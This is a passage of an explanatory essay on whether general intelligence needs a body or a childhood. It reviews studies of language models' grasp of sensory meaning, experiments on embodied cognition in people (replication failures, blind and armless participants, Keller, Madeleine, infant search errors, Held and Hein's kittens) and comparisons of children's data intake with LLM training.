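Step 1 is the claim that the four properties are enough for intelligence. If so, and if none of them needs a body, then intelligence doesn't need one either. But to show that intelligence requires grounding, Ma and Narayanan also need the claim that nothing can be intelligent without at least one of the properties that require grounding. They defend this by going through five published definitions of intelligence and arguing that prediction alone satisfies none of them, so their conclusion depends on how good those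 definitions are.

The bigger difficulty is that step 1 requires little of an intelligent system. A program that learns Go by playing against itself has a goal, predicts how games will turn out, receives feedback on its moves and improves with practice. It seems to meet step 1's standard for intelligence without having a body. But it can only play Go, so it isn't evidence about whether AGI needs a body.

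Ma and Narayanan's answer to the objection that physical intuition requires a body has the same problem. They say that intelligence is mastery of an agent's own environment, so an agent that lives online doesn't need physical intuition. But an AGI does need some, because people use it in ordinary cognitive tasks, such as judging whether a ladder could have fallen the way a witness describes. Ma and Narayanan add that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that sensory experience in a body may be "the only tractable way", which would satisfy many people who think AI needs robots.

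#### The definition of embodiment

Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as "spatial presence in the physical world", and they don't count the computer an agent runs on as its body. By this definition, a simulated animal that gets hungry and bumps into simulated trees is not embodied. Bisk and colleagues would call it embodied, and so might anyone who thinks a body matters because of how it shapes thinking. They could accept that a physical body is unnecessary without changing their views.

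Ma and Narayanan also define an agent as something that continuously senses and acts in an environment. Critics of LLMs often want AI systems to have a body because it would let them do this. The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper's title suggests, and part of their remaining disagreement is about what "body" means.

The example is also open to doubt because an instruction like "pack the vase so it doesn't break" works only if the cooperative person already knows how much padding a vase needs. This hardly matters if the agent sells code, so the example is fairly convincing about online work. It is less so about the "arbitrarily complex tasks" that Ma and Narayanan claim an ideal version of the agent could do.

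### Rating words for smell and touch

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models capture sensory aspects of word meaning. They had four models from 2023 rate about 4,400 English words and compared their ratings with those people gave in two large surveys.

Seven of the 18 scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience the thing a word describes through a given sense, such as experiencing a flower by smelling it. The last five measured how much people experience it by moving a given part of the body. At first the models replied that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked them to rate human experience instead.

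People disagree about such ratings too. Xu and colleagues therefore compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Trained on | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
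| PaLM 2 | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All the models did better on the general scales than on the others. Xu and colleagues think that a model learns little about sensation from language alone, and less about movement, and that training on images helps. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to sight. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation with people's ratings for sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, while for the foot and leg it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and people ranked the words identically.

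The evidence that training on images helps is weaker than it looks. Gemini was trained on images and video but did not match people on any of the sensory scales. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways unrelated to images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images because the companies publish so little about training.

GPT-4 also agreed with people about taste roughly as closely as people agreed with one another. The gap was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5. Pictures are unlikely to have closed it, because human ratings for taste and sight are almost unrelated. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a model released at the end of 2024 and trained on text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore explain much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

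Xu and colleagues consider a similar explanation for the low scores for movement, alongside the idea that such knowledge depends on having a body. People seldom write about how they move. Few novels mention that a character used her torso to get out of a chair, so a model may have had little to learn from. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues, who found that models did substantially better after further training on some of the human ratings, even though this added no sensory input.

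It is also unclear what a rating shows. A model can correctly rate flowers as something people experience largely by smell and still be unable to identify a rose by its scent. A perfumer would need that ability, but someone writing a gardening column could mostly manage with knowledge about how people experience flowers, much as people born blind can talk sensibly about colour.

### Colour and direction from text

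Other experiments have tested whether models can learn the structure of perception from text alone. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) studied text-only models that predate ChatGPT. It compared their representations of colour words with a standard map of human colour vision, in which similar shades lie close together. The two arrangements matched to a significant extent, more so for warm colours than for cool ones.

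In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models up to GPT-4 how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli were. The answers correlated with people's judgements in every domain, and those about colour reproduced the colour wheel. Training on images gave GPT-4 no particular advantage in vision, a further reason to doubt that images explain its results in the study by Xu and colleagues.

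A model can also learn about concepts in general from text. Qiu and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs descriptions and asked them for the word each one described. The models' internal representations of the words captured human judgements and resembled patterns of activity in people's brains. The researchers conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without contact with the world.

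A model might know that orange lies between red and yellow and still be unable to say which of three paint samples is orange. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how much help a model needs to connect words to what they describe. They showed models what "left" meant in a small grid made of text characters, then checked whether the models could apply "right" in a similar grid. They ran a similar test with colours. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3, from 2020, could often generalise from a few examples to words it had not been shown.

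A grid of text characters is a very simple world, but the result fits Harnad's point about zebras. If a model has learned from text how a whole set of words relate to one another, it may need contact with only a few of the things they name. Senses would then be useful to a machine, but it wouldn't have to learn every word the way the three-year-old learned "banana".

### What comes to mind first

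Newer models still differ from people in what they associate with a word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. It used abstract words because these have no single object to point to. A person who hears "art" may think of a particular painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

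The models had to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four groups:

- perception and movement
- emotions and other internal states
- social matters
- verbal associations

Chlapanis and colleagues then checked whether the models used each group for the same words as people did. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two sets of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

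When the models instead rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch and emotion, the best one reached 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. The models can therefore predict fairly well which words people connect with touch or emotion, but they don't use those connections in the same way when they answer freely.

This difference between models and people is real, but a lack of senses may not explain it. The models mentioned perception and movement about as often as people did. They fell short mainly on emotions and internal states, and gave more verbal associations than people did. Advocates of internal embodiment, such as Kadambi and colleagues, might have predicted that. But developers also train chatbots to give tidy, impersonal answers, so a chatbot that lists "law" and "fairness" for "justice" may be answering as they intended.

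The human figures also come from groups, while each model answered ten times. One person who answered ten times might not match a group of other people very well either. It also isn't clear that the difference would make a model worse at its work. A lawyer who hears "justice" might first think of a landlord who kept her deposit, but she doesn't need that memory to read a lease.

Chlapanis and colleagues did not test what images, video or action contribute. That would require training two models on the same text and giving only one of them the extra experience. The closest result they cite comes from a 2021 study by Pezzelle and colleagues, which compared older models trained with and without images. Images brought the models closer to people's judgements about pairs of concrete words, but made little difference for abstract ones.

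## What does research on human bodies and thought show?

People who think AI needs a body often argue from how the human mind works. In *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, Kremelberg cites research that links language to the brain areas controlling movement. He concludes that the evidence "likely applies to all agents" and that an AGI's body should be as similar as possible to a human one.

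Kremelberg starts from the dependence claim, that human thought relies on the body. Research on people can test this claim, though it can't show what all agents need. Psychologists have tested it by disturbing people's movement or sight while they think, and by studying people whose bodies or senses have been unusual since birth or infancy.

### Concepts made from seeing and moving

In 1999 the American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that people think with the same brain systems they use to see, hear and move. Someone who rides a bicycle remembers parts of the experience, such as the look of the wheels and the push of the pedals. When they later think about bicycles, their brain partly recreates that experience, a process psychologists call simulation. What it recreates depends on the purpose. A person wondering whether a bicycle will fit in the hall simulates its shape, while a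 person dreading a hill simulates the pedalling. People can also combine old experiences to think about things they have never seen, such as dragons.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made a similar argument about abstract ideas in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They thought that expressions such as "prices rise" and "spirits sink" reflect how people think. People have seen piles get higher as someone adds to them and have felt their bodies droop when they are sad, so they use what they know about up and down to reason about quantities and moods. Kremelberg notes that this suggests a creature with a different body might have a different concept of happiness.

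If Lakoff and Johnson are right, a system without a body might struggle with abstract subjects such as economics as well as with physical objects. But an idea's origin in bodily experience doesn't show that people still need that experience to understand it. People can understand the word "deadline" without knowing that it once meant a line around a prison that inmates could be shot for crossing.

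### Part of the thought or a side effect

Brain scans show that reading a word like "kick" tends to activate areas that control the legs. On the strong view of embodiment, this activity is part of understanding the word, so someone whose brain could not produce it would lack at least some of the concept. On the weak view, the activity only accompanies understanding, just as a reader's mouth may water at the word "lemon" without this being how she understands it.

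The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza defended a version of the weak reading in 2008. They proposed that concepts are abstract symbols connected to the systems for sensing and moving, and that activity can spread in either direction between the two. On their account, someone without those systems would still have a concept of kicking, but a poorer and more isolated one.

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, distinguish three possibilities. Simulation could be necessary for thinking with a concept, it could help without being necessary, or it could make no difference. They argue that the results of many well-known experiments fit all three. For example, people who have just read about an eagle in the sky are quicker to recognise a picture of an eagle if its wings are spread. They may have pictured the bird, or just known that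 flying eagles spread their wings. To tell the possibilities apart, researchers have to interfere with simulation and see whether people get worse at the task.

### The pen experiment

In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published one of the best-known studies in the field. Participants read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen" and moved a hand towards or away from themselves to indicate that the sentence made sense. They started moving sooner when the hand movement matched the direction described in the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or about 9% of the average response time. Researchers call this the action-sentence compatibility effect, and many took it as evidence that people understand such sentences partly by simulating the movement.

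Glenberg and Kaschak later joined an attempt to repeat the result. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, combined data from 18 laboratories and 1,278 people. They published their plan beforehand, including a rule to treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence and let go once they decided it made sense. They then pressed a second key, either nearer to them or further away. The table gives the average time in milliseconds before native English speakers let go.

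| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away from the listener | 1,941 | 1,942 |

To find the effect, add the two times in which the directions differ and subtract the two in which they match:

(1,929 + 1,941) − (1,928 + 1,942) = 0

The full analysis estimated that the effect for these speakers was within about half a per cent of zero, and none of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

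Some defenders of embodiment think the average hides differences between participants. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* notes that in almost every laboratory the individual results formed two clusters, with some people faster when the directions matched and others slower. It also calls the procedure complex, since participants had to decide on each trial whether to respond and in which direction. The clusters need an explanation, but the original theory predicted only the first. They may also be an artifact of how the sentences were assigned. Each participant heard only some of the sentences in the matching condition, so a few sentences that drew slow responses could raise one person's result and lower another's.

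The effect still appears in smaller studies. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (Cai, Qi and Fan, 2025) reports it for sentences about other people, although it reversed when readers were prompted to take the perspective of the person receiving the action. If the effect can go in either direction, researchers need to predict the direction in advance.

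Morey and colleagues say that their result weakens the evidence from experiments like theirs but has no clear implications for other kinds of evidence, such as brain imaging. That is fair, although imaging alone can't show whether the strong or the weak reading is correct.

### Stimulating the motor cortex

A more direct test is to change the activity of the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, while people read about actions. Researchers can do this by holding a magnetic coil against the head. *The Body of Evidence* describes an early experiment by Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues, who found that stimulating the hand area sped up responses to arm words and stimulating the leg area sped up responses to leg words.

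Solana and Santiago (2022), in *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension*, collected 43 studies that stimulated the brain's motor areas with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents. Forty of them supported embodiment. But they estimated that the studies had less than a 30% chance of detecting the effects they sought, mainly because such studies test few people. Even if all the effects were real, only about 13 of the 43 studies should have succeeded, so researchers and journals had probably left many failures unpublished.

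A later preregistered experiment, *No support for a causal role of primary motor cortex* (Solana, Escámez and colleagues, 2024), also counted against the strong reading. *Does the Motor System Play a Causal Role In Action Language Comprehension?* (Solana, Binney and colleagues, 2026) announced a test across several laboratories.

Evidence from brain damage has a similar problem. Many studies reported that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement, have particular trouble with words for actions. Ostarek and Bottini note that many of these studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in more than whether they describe actions. A preregistered study with carefully matched wording did not find this difficulty.

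### Visual noise

The evidence for sight is better. Ostarek and Bottini describe an experiment in which Davis and colleagues asked 205 people whether words named living things, while they also did a second task that involved looking at meaningless shapes. The second task interfered more with judgments about things that people know largely by sight, so it should interfere more with "cloud" than with "thunder".

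In another experiment, Edmiston and Lupyan showed people meaningless visual patterns while asking them about objects. The patterns made people worse at answering questions such as whether a table is round, but not questions such as whether it is furniture. This also helps with the problem of the eagle, because a meaningless pattern is unlikely to remind anyone of a fact about tables. Several other experiments with different methods support the same conclusion.

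These results make it likely that simulation plays some role. It may help without being necessary, since the patterns made people worse at answering the questions but did not prevent them from answering. Most of the experiments used single words. In one that used whole sentences, visual noise did not reliably remove the advantage for matching pictures, so simulation may matter less when people follow a story or read a contract.

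### Recognising actions without arms

Researchers cannot prevent a person from ever moving their arms, but they can study people born without arms. If understanding an action means simulating it with one's own body, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with their hands.

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested whether perceiving and interpreting actions requires motor simulation, using eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, these participants recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people did.

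One reply is that people born without hands or arms made up for them by using their feet or their imagination. Psychologists used to think they could detect imagined movement with pictures of hands. People take longer to say whether a pictured hand is a left or a right one if the position would be awkward for their own hand, as though they were imagining turning it. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports the same pattern in a man who was born without arms and had never had phantom sensations of them. He was as fast and accurate as the people he was compared with. But according to Ostarek and Bottini, people born with one or both hands missing have often been about a second slower at this task.

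Vannuscorps and Caramazza have since changed their minds on one point, in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). They compared eight people born without normal arms with 27 others. They first showed both groups longer and longer clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. The people born without normal arms needed to see no more of a clip than the others did to recognize the action.

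They then used moving dots at the joints of a body to show 20 arm actions and 20 actions that mainly involved the legs. Kadambi and colleagues used the same kind of display to test AI models. The seven participants who had legs typically recognised 18 leg actions but only 10 arm actions, compared with 17 and 14 for the comparison group. The eighth, who had no legs either, did worse on both kinds. When the researchers showed the same arm actions as ordinary video, both groups recognised nearly all of them.

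So having arms probably helps people to recognise arm movements when the picture is poor. This gives some support to Kadambi and colleagues, who attribute human success with the dots to bodily experience. But people who have never been able to perform ordinary actions can still recognise them, and could name half of the arm actions from a few dots. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly reports that some people with facial paralysis from birth read other people's expressions efficiently.

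Vannuscorps and Caramazza also describe a patient known as J.R., in whom a disease gradually damaged the parts of the brain that control actions. Over three years, J.R. got worse at performing actions but remained as quick and accurate as other people at recognising them. Defenders can say that someone born without arms has a lifetime to develop other methods, but that explanation works less well for J.R.

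Ostarek and Bottini raise the more difficult objection that someone who cannot simulate performing an action may simulate seeing it instead. If so, these studies show that recognising actions does not require movement, but leave open whether it requires some form of sensory simulation.

### Colour without sight

Colour is a better test because people can perceive it only by sight. Someone born blind can't learn what red looks like by touching a tomato.

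Blind people know a good deal about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts, reports that many can say that red is closer to orange than to green. When researchers ask some of them to compare many pairs of colours, their answers form the same colour wheel as sighted people's. Language models trained only on text later produced a similar result. Blind people also expect two lemons to have the same colour, but not two cars.

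Blind people know less about particular cases. Blind participants in one study did not seem to know what colours animals usually are, perhaps because people seldom mention that a bear is brown. They do better with fruit, whose colour can show whether it is ripe. Their knowledge of size also has gaps. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

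A defender of embodiment could reply that blind people understand colours by comparing them with other sensations, like the blind man the English philosopher John Locke wrote about, who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Researchers tested this by scanning people's brains while they compared colour words. In sighted people, activity in an area involved in seeing colour reflected how similar the colours were, whereas in blind people, activity in areas associated with language did. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that sensory simulation is probably not strictly necessary for thinking with concepts.

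The scans don't rule out that blind people sometimes use such comparisons, but the conclusion seems reasonable for the knowledge the studies tested. It doesn't extend to everything people do with colour. A blind man may know that navy goes with grey, for example, and still need someone to tell him which shirt he has picked up.

### Children who can hardly move

Researchers cannot ethically restrict children's movement, as one experiment did with kittens, so they have to study children whose illnesses limit their movement. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with its intermediate form usually learn to sit but, without treatment, never walk on their own. They generally learn to talk, and their intelligence is usually in the normal range.

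This counts against the idea that children have to explore on foot to think, but it doesn't show that they could think without acting at all. Most of these children can move their eyes and hands, and a child who asks her father to bring the cat closer is acting on the world through him. The children also feel what touches them and see other people move.

Evidence from cerebral palsy is harder to interpret. Some children with the condition can barely control any part of their bodies and are highly intelligent, while others have learning difficulties. Cerebral palsy results from injury or abnormal development in the brain, which can affect thinking directly, so a lack of movement may not be the cause of these difficulties.

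### Helen Keller

Turing cited Helen Keller to show that education needs only some means of communication between teacher and pupil. Keller was 19 months old when an illness left her deaf and blind, so she had already seen, heard and begun to speak. When her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in 1887, she was six and communicated with her family through gestures she had made up.

In the best-known episode of Keller's education, Sullivan held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller later wrote that this was when she understood that things have names. The episode fits Harnad's account of grounding well, since she learned the word by feeling the water. But she later learned most of what she knew from language, and she graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904.

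Some readers complained that Helen Keller should not write about sights and sounds. In *The World I Live In* (1908) she answered that she could understand how scarlet differs from crimson because an orange smells different from a grapefruit. Her answer supports the defenders of embodiment, who think blind people make this kind of comparison. It also shows that such a comparison can preserve very little, since all one can learn about scarlet from the smell of an orange is that two similar things can differ.

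Keller's life shows that touch can do much of the work of sight and hearing, but it leaves open what would happen without touch.

### Madeleine

Lenat's side cited Madeleine against Dreyfus because she had handled even less of the world than Keller. Oliver Sacks described her in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was 60 when he met her, had been blind from birth, and had cerebral palsy. Others had always cared for her and had read to her a great deal, and Sacks found her intelligent and very well informed.

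Madeleine told Sacks that her hands were useless. They could feel touch, warmth and pain, but she couldn't recognise an object by holding it. Sacks suspected that she had never learned to use her hands because other people had always done everything for her. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach now and then, and one day she reached out and took a bagel. Within a year she was modelling heads in clay.

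The later part of Madeleine's story supports Lenat's position at least as well as the part his side used. She had spent decades learning about things she had never explored by hand, and when she began to explore them, she could use that knowledge to identify them. This resembles Harnad's example of recognising a zebra from a description. Harry Collins took her case as evidence that conversation can make up for a great deal of missing bodily experience.

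Dreyfus correctly replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that other people could move around. She could also hear, and she knew what it was like to be hungry or cold. Her case comes from one doctor's story for general readers, which doesn't show how she would have done on a test of common sense. Even so, it shows that people can learn a lot about ordinary objects without handling them in the ordinary way.

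### What all these people still had

Defenders of embodiment can reply that all these people had living bodies, at least some working senses, inherited human brains and other people to care for them.

People may be able to do without any one of sight, arms or walking because something else takes over, but still need some senses and some movement. None of the cases rules this out.

But this reply contradicts the strong reading of the experiments, which predicts that a person needs arms to understand reaching, or sight to understand colour. If any sense or limb can substitute for any other, the particular form of the body also matters much less than Kremelberg suggests when he asks for an artificial body as human as possible. The remaining claim is that a person needs some kind of body, and no human case could refute it because everyone has one.

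When people born without hands watch someone use their hands, much the same network of brain areas becomes active as in other people. Perhaps evolution built into the brain some of what our ancestors learned by moving, so that a person can partly do without that experience. A machine would not inherit this, but its designers could try to build it in or train the machine on data from people, who do have bodies.

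Having carers also made a great difference. In the roughly five years between her illness and Sullivan's arrival, Keller had touch, smell and a human brain, but she learned to communicate only by gestures.

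## Does general intelligence need a childhood?

Every human takes years to become intelligent. A newborn can't talk, sit up or find a toy that someone has moved, and needs roughly two decades to become an adult who can read a contract. Nobody has skipped childhood, so some psychologists and roboticists think a machine would need something like it.

They may mean different things by this:

- Order: a learner has to acquire some abilities before others.
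- Action: a learner has to do things and see what happens, because watching is not enough.
- History: growing up matters in itself, so a system that reached the same final state in another way would still lack something.

For example, a robot that learned everything at once by trial and error would refute the claim about order but not the claim about action.

### Six lessons from babies

The best-known advice to engineers comes from Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005). Linda Smith is a psychologist and Michael Gasser a computer scientist, both at Indiana University. They thought that starting as a baby was crucial to the flexible and inventive intelligence of human beings, and they drew six lessons for people who build intelligent machines:

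1. Use several senses at once, so that each can teach the others.
2. Develop in stages, and don't start out smart.
3. Let the body and the physical world do some of the work.
4. Explore without a goal.
5. Learn from more experienced partners.
6. Learn a language.

An experiment with plastic buckets illustrates the lesson about the senses. Nine-month-olds are worse at getting a toy out of a clear box with an opening on one side than out of an opaque one. They can see the toy in the clear box, so they reach straight for it and hit the plastic. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave some eight-month-olds clear buckets to play with at home and others opaque ones. They told the parents only to put the buckets in the toy box. A month later, the infants who had played with clear buckets quickly found the opening in a clear box, while the others failed. The first group had learned by touch what a solid but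 transparent surface looks like.

Smith and Gasser think the order in which abilities develop matters because each new ability changes what a child can experience. A baby who can reach discovers that some things squeak, and one who can crawl sees the sofa from behind. They doubt that engineers could do just as well by building a baby that looked, listened, reached and walked from the first day, mainly because of experiments on animals. Opening kittens' eyes early disrupts the development of their sense of smell. Hein reported that kittens cannot learn to guide a paw by sight until they can guide their walking by sight.

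These experiments show that a change of order can harm a brain that evolved to develop in a particular order. Machines did not evolve that way, so the results for artificial networks are more relevant, and they are mixed. In 1993 the psychologist Jeffrey Elman found that a small network learned an artificial grammar only if it started with simple sentences or a short memory. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks did as well or better when they were trained on the whole language from the start. In 2023 many entrants in BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, arranged the text from easy to hard. The organisers concluded that this mostly didn't help.

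Developers do train LLMs in stages, but they choose the order because it works, and it is little like the order in which a child learns. They train a model on large amounts of internet text before training it to answer questions politely, which children learn to do before they can read.

### Reaching for the wrong place

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised a game that has become a standard test of infant development. An experimenter hides a toy under lid A, and the infant finds it. After several rounds, the experimenter hides the toy under lid B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, infants of eight to twelve months typically reach for A again. Piaget thought they did not yet fully understand that objects exist independently of their own actions.

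Thelen, Schöner, Scheier and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained this "A-not-B error" using only looking, planning, reaching and remembering, without mentioning what infants know about objects. In their model, each possible direction of reach has a level of activation, and the infant reaches in whichever direction becomes active enough. Seeing the toy go under lid B raises the activation at B, but this soon fades. Each earlier reach to A has left a memory that keeps A slightly active.

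Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that seeing the toy hidden gives B an activation of 10, which halves every second, and that memory gives A a steady 3. An infant who may reach immediately goes to B, because 10 is more than 3. After three seconds, B has fallen to

10 / 2³ = 1.25

so the infant goes to A. If the experimenter makes the hiding more exciting, so that B starts at 30, it is still at 3.75 after three seconds, and the infant gets it right. The real model consists of equations for the whole range of directions, with some random variation.

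Experiments support the model on this point. In *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching*, Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009) used a version of the game in which about 80% of infants aged eight to ten months usually make the error. The infants made fewer errors without a delay, and they needed a more striking cue to overcome a delay of three seconds. The model also predicts that infants will make the error when the experimenter hides nothing and only draws attention to one of two objects in plain view. Wilson and Golonka, in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, report that they do, and that researchers have produced the error in two-year-olds by making the reaching task harder. A poor grasp of hidden objects doesn't easily explain either result.

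According to *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026), most researchers now attribute the error instead to immature executive functions, the abilities that let people keep something in mind and resist a habit, and connect it with the growth of the front part of the brain. Both this explanation and the model involve a habit overriding a weak memory, but they differ on how much reaching itself matters. Some studies find that infants do better if they only have to look towards the toy, but others find no difference.

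Moving around seems to help infants succeed at the game. Smith and Gasser report that infants stop making the search error when they begin to crawl or walk. Infants whom researchers put in baby walkers, months before they could move around by themselves, also learned to search correctly sooner. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* adds that psychologists think the abilities behind such searches contribute to forming concepts and learning language.

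So acting can speed up development, but the walker studies don't show that infants must crawl or walk to develop. Children with spinal muscular atrophy who never walk on their own usually have normal intelligence. No one has shown that people must make the A-not-B error as infants to reason well as adults.

### The kittens in the carousel

The most famous evidence that a learner has to act comes from an experiment on kittens. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and bars and pulleys transmitted its movements to a small carriage carrying the other kitten, so both saw much the same thing.

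Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked chose the shallow side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the sides apart. The kittens that had ridden recovered after a few days of running free in the light. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to move themselves to develop normal visual skills.

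Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking but failed with the other. This result makes it unlikely that the riding kittens in the first experiment had simply become timid or weak. It doesn't rule out that kittens pay less attention to their surroundings while riding.

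Richard Walk and his colleagues tested that possibility in 1988. They let some kittens that could not walk around watch toy cars racing on a track, and let others start a motorised cart by lifting their heads. Both groups could later tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens that had spent as long in the light with nothing interesting to do could not. Walk's group concluded that attention mattered more than walking.

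Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, object that Walk's kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they could learn how each movement changed what they saw. They find a different problem in a newer experiment with pairs of mice. One mouse controlled a virtual scene by walking on a large ball, while the other saw the same scene but could not influence it. The second mouse's visual cortex developed poorly. But its attempts to walk could conflict with what it saw, so it was learning from scrambled information, which is worse than merely watching.

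Held also studied human adults, who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. They learned to compensate when they walked around but not when an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Other researchers found that people could adapt while someone else moved them, or even without moving. Bermejo and colleagues say that by the 1970s most of the field thought moving oneself helps but isn't essential. Enactivists, including Bermejo's group, still think it is essential.

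*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), by three AI researchers at Huawei, cites the kittens as evidence of the "vital role of embodied interaction in shaping cognitive abilities". The experiment supports much less than that, because it tested whether kittens could use their eyes to guide their legs, for example to avoid a cliff, and not the other abilities an office worker needs.

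A better general argument for acting is that watching often can't show whether one thing causes another. Someone who only watches a street from a window will see umbrellas and puddles appear together. They could quickly learn that umbrellas don't cause puddles by opening an umbrella on a dry day. But as Ma and Narayanan pointed out, a program can run experiments too, at least on other software, and it can read about the experiments of others.

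### Copying what took years to learn

Once engineers have trained a neural network, they can copy its weights to another computer. If both computers run it the same way, the copy gives the same answers as the original without being trained itself. Training the original may have taken months, but copying it takes minutes or hours.

So an individual machine doesn't need its own history to have an ability. People do, because nobody knows how to copy a brain. Even if a robot had to spend twenty years growing up, a company could raise one and sell a million copies. The copies would need much the same body, since a robot with longer arms would misjudge its reach and have to relearn some skills.

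One could reply that the copy inherits the original's history, just as a photocopied letter still means what its writer intended. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a case without inheritance, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical double of him. This "Swampman" goes to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson argued that it can't recognise them, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean anything by its words. Mollo and Millière's theory of reference has a similar consequence, because it also makes what a state refers to depend on how the state came about.

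They may be right about meaning, but Swampman can do everything Davidson could do. It would count as generally intelligent under definitions of AGI based on what a system can do. A system can therefore acquire general intelligence through its history without that history being part of what general intelligence is.

Copying a trained machine doesn't show that a machine could become intelligent with no history, because somebody had to train the original. The more practical question is whether training can be very different from a childhood and still work.

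### How much a child takes in

Children seem to learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do.

Suppose a child hears 15,000 words a day. Real numbers vary a great deal between families. By the child's fourth birthday this comes to

15,000 × 365 × 4 ≈ 22 million words

Developers of the leading models rarely say how much text they use. The Chinese company Alibaba did for Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, and gave a figure of about 36 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is

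36 trillion × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

or about 1.2 million times as many as the child has heard. At 15,000 words a day, it would take a person nearly five million years to hear them all.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this comparison leaves out most of what children learn from, because they can also see. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. In 2024 he assumed that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, which gives

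16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He compared this with an LLM trained on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and concluded that the child had taken in about fifty times as much data as the model.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks LeCun assumed one byte a second for each of about two million nerve fibres, which reduces the child's total to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, about the same as the child's total.

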